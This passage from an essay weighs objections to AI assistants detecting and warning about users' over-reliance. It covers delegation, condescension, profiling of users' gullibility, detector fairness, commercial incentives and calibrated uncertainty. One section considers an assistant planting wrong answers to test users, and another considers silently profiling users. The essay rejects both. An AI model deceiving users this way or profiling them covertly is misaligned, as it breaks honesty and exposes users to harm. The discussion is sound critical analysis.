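These are statements of intent. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match their ideals, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

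### Objections to intervening

#### Adults who chose to delegate

A user may know that the assistant makes mistakes and still let it estimate a job, because she has better uses for her time. If the assistant asks her to reconsider, it treats her deliberate choice as a sign that she defers too much.

Over-deference differs from delegation, however. A user who over-defers wants a good estimate but gets a worse one than she could have had. A note on how accurate the assistant is likely to be helps her decide for herself, and she can ignore it. These are much better reasons for adding a note than for withholding an answer she has asked for. They don't justify repeating the note once she has read it and asked for the estimate anyway, so the assistant should then drop the subject.

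#### Condescension

A warning about over-reliance can insult a person who was thinking carefully. In the illustrative example, 180 of the 260 people warned would not have been over-relying on the assistant. Some might also take it as a sign of distrust and reject good advice.

The wording matters a lot, because telling users "You may be relying on me too much" passes judgment on them. A colleague might ask anyone "Which part of this job are you least sure about?", though an expert may still find that question tiresome if it comes with every estimate.

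#### Covert profiling

To estimate whether someone defers too much, an assistant has to keep a running record of how easily she is persuaded and how good her judgment is. Few people would expect a writing or planning tool to do this. Such records could also do harm if other people obtained them, since a fraudster could use them to find people who are easily persuaded.

Under OpenAI's rules on context, this could happen without the user's knowledge. As Mowshowitz summarises them, GPT should use a person's history to adjust its answers, silently or naturally where possible, without overgeneralising or revealing private information. Silent adjustment seems harmless for a preferred programming language, but it is harder to defend for an estimate of the user's gullibility, which she might dispute if she knew about it.

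Good teachers and doctors form similar impressions and would give worse advice without them, though their impressions don't sit in a company's database. An assistant could come closer to their position by basing its estimate only on the current conversation and then discarding it. If it kept the estimate for longer, it could let the user see, correct and delete it. Disclosure might change how she behaves and so make the estimate less accurate, but that seems acceptable.

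#### Unequal treatment of groups

A detector can burden groups unequally even if it never uses age or nationality. Some people write "you know better than me" out of politeness, and people working in a second language may paste more text. Suppose these habits raise one group's false-alarm rate from 20% to 40%. Careful members of this group would then get twice as many needless warnings as careful people elsewhere. If 10% of the group over-defer and the detector still catches 80% of them, only 18% of the group's flags would be right.

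Even if error rates are equal across groups, a flag is less likely to be right in a group where fewer people over-defer. If 80% of people who over-defer and 80% of those who don't are classified correctly, 31% of flags are right in a group where 10% over-defer, compared with 63% in a group where 30% do.

Doing nothing can also be unfair, so a better remedy is for the developer to measure the detector's error rates for each group and withdraw it where they are too high. This requires knowing which group people belong to, which makes the privacy problem worse. The developer could limit the intrusion by measuring error rates only on volunteers who agree to share that information.

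#### Pushing users into under-use

Laboratory participants usually give numerical advice too little weight, so an assistant that discourages reliance may be correcting the less common error. The problem grows as assistants improve. If a user's typical error is 15 hours and the assistant's is 10, the optimal weight on the assistant's advice is 0.69, and a user who gives it 0.80 defers slightly too much. If a new version's typical error is 5 hours, the optimal weight rises to 0.90, and the same user now defers too little. A detector tuned to the old version would still warn her to rely on the assistant less, when she should rely on it more.

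This is a reason to count rejected good advice as a loss, as the threshold calculation does, and to recalculate the optimal weight whenever the model changes. An even-handed assistant would also address under-use by telling users when it has strong grounds for an answer they have dismissed. Users might reasonably suspect its motives, so it should explain those grounds and not just repeat the answer.

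### Testing users with wrong advice

An assistant could test directly for over-deference by giving a wrong answer on purpose and seeing whether the user accepts it. Researchers have done this in several experiments, including the one that planted errors in a chatbot's moon-survival rankings and travel advice. Participants in such experiments have agreed to take part in a study, their answers normally have no consequences outside it, and researchers normally tell them about the errors afterwards.

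A live user hasn't agreed to be tested with planted errors. She asked for the assistant's best answer and would assume that a planted error was part of it. She might also pass the error to a client before the assistant corrected it. Such a test conflicts with the stated norms of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI wants its models to be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to care for users' wellbeing without being dishonest.

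A planted error would also reveal little, because users who rely on the assistant sensibly accept some wrong answers too. If users who defer too much accept 80% of planted errors and other users accept 40%, one accepted error would raise the probability of over-deference from 10% to only 18%.

Testing users with wrong answers could be acceptable if they consent. For example, an employer could offer a training session and announce that some of the answers in it are wrong, though people would then be more alert than usual. When the assistant finds a genuine mistake of its own, it should tell the user straight away, and her reply may show whether she had already noticed.

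### The commercial incentive to leave reliance alone

Companies that sell access to an assistant generally benefit when people use it more. Askell and colleagues describe Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success, and they warn that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. They want people to return to Claude because it is useful, not out of compulsion.

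OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published seven months before the October revision, explains why the company has a Model Spec and describes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

Such commitments matter because the company decides which gains and losses determine the threshold. Most of the benefit of a needed warning goes to the user, while the company may notice mainly the irritation. If the company gains a tenth as much from a needed warning as it loses from a needless one, then, counting only its own gains and losses, it should stay silent unless the probability of over-deference exceeds 91%. User ratings won't necessarily correct this, since the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as potentially disempowering received more approval than average.

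Competition provides some pressure the other way, because business customers can compare results and may change supplier if bad estimates lose them money. But this pressure is weakest for over-deference, because users who accept errors without checking are the least likely to discover them.

Steyvers and Mayer's planner would need particular care in a commercial product. Preserving engagement helps the user when the advice is perfect. But if the advice were fallible and the planner were still designed for perfect advice, it would count a user's justified scepticism as lost engagement and act to reverse it.

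Companies can also have a reason to warn too much. A disclaimer on every answer may protect them from blame while giving users little help with any particular decision. Askell and colleagues explicitly reject advice made overly cautious by fear of liability.

### Acting on the answer instead of the person

Many of these difficulties arise because the assistant tries to judge the user. It could instead judge its own answer, and tell the user how confident it is and what is worth checking. This requires no profile of the user and no initial estimate from them. Beginners and experts also get the same information, which they can combine with what they already know.

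Over-deference can come from the assistant's answer as much as from the user's habits. Suppose a user's typical error is 15 hours and the assistant's is usually 10, and she gives all its estimates the appropriate weight of 0.69. On an unfamiliar kind of job, the assistant's typical error is 30 hours, so the optimal weight falls to 0.20. If the assistant presents its estimate in the usual way, she has no reason to give it less weight. Her typical error on such jobs is then about 21 hours, compared with 15 if she ignored the assistant and 13 at the optimal weight. A detector that measured only her general tendency to defer would miss this, because that tendency is sound.

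The assistant could prevent most of this loss with a statement such as: "My estimate is 60 hours, but anything from 30 to 90 is plausible. Most of the doubt is about testing, so it would help to check how many rounds the client expects." The range gives her a reason to put less weight on the figure. The check would draw on information that she may have and the assistant lacks.

Putting the same caveat on every answer would not have this effect, and most of the people who saw it would not need it. In the illustrative population, 10% of users over-defer. That is below the threshold for a note on the draft plan and about equal to the threshold for a note on the quote.

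Stating uncertainty works only if the assistant is well calibrated and the user pays attention, and it doesn't reveal how accurate the user is. It therefore still helps to pay attention to the user, especially when she has volunteered the evidence. If she says that 40 hours is normal for this client and then writes "but you know best, I'll quote 60", the assistant can ask what the client's earlier jobs involved before she sends the quote. It can do this without assessing her character, because she has just mentioned information that could improve the answer.
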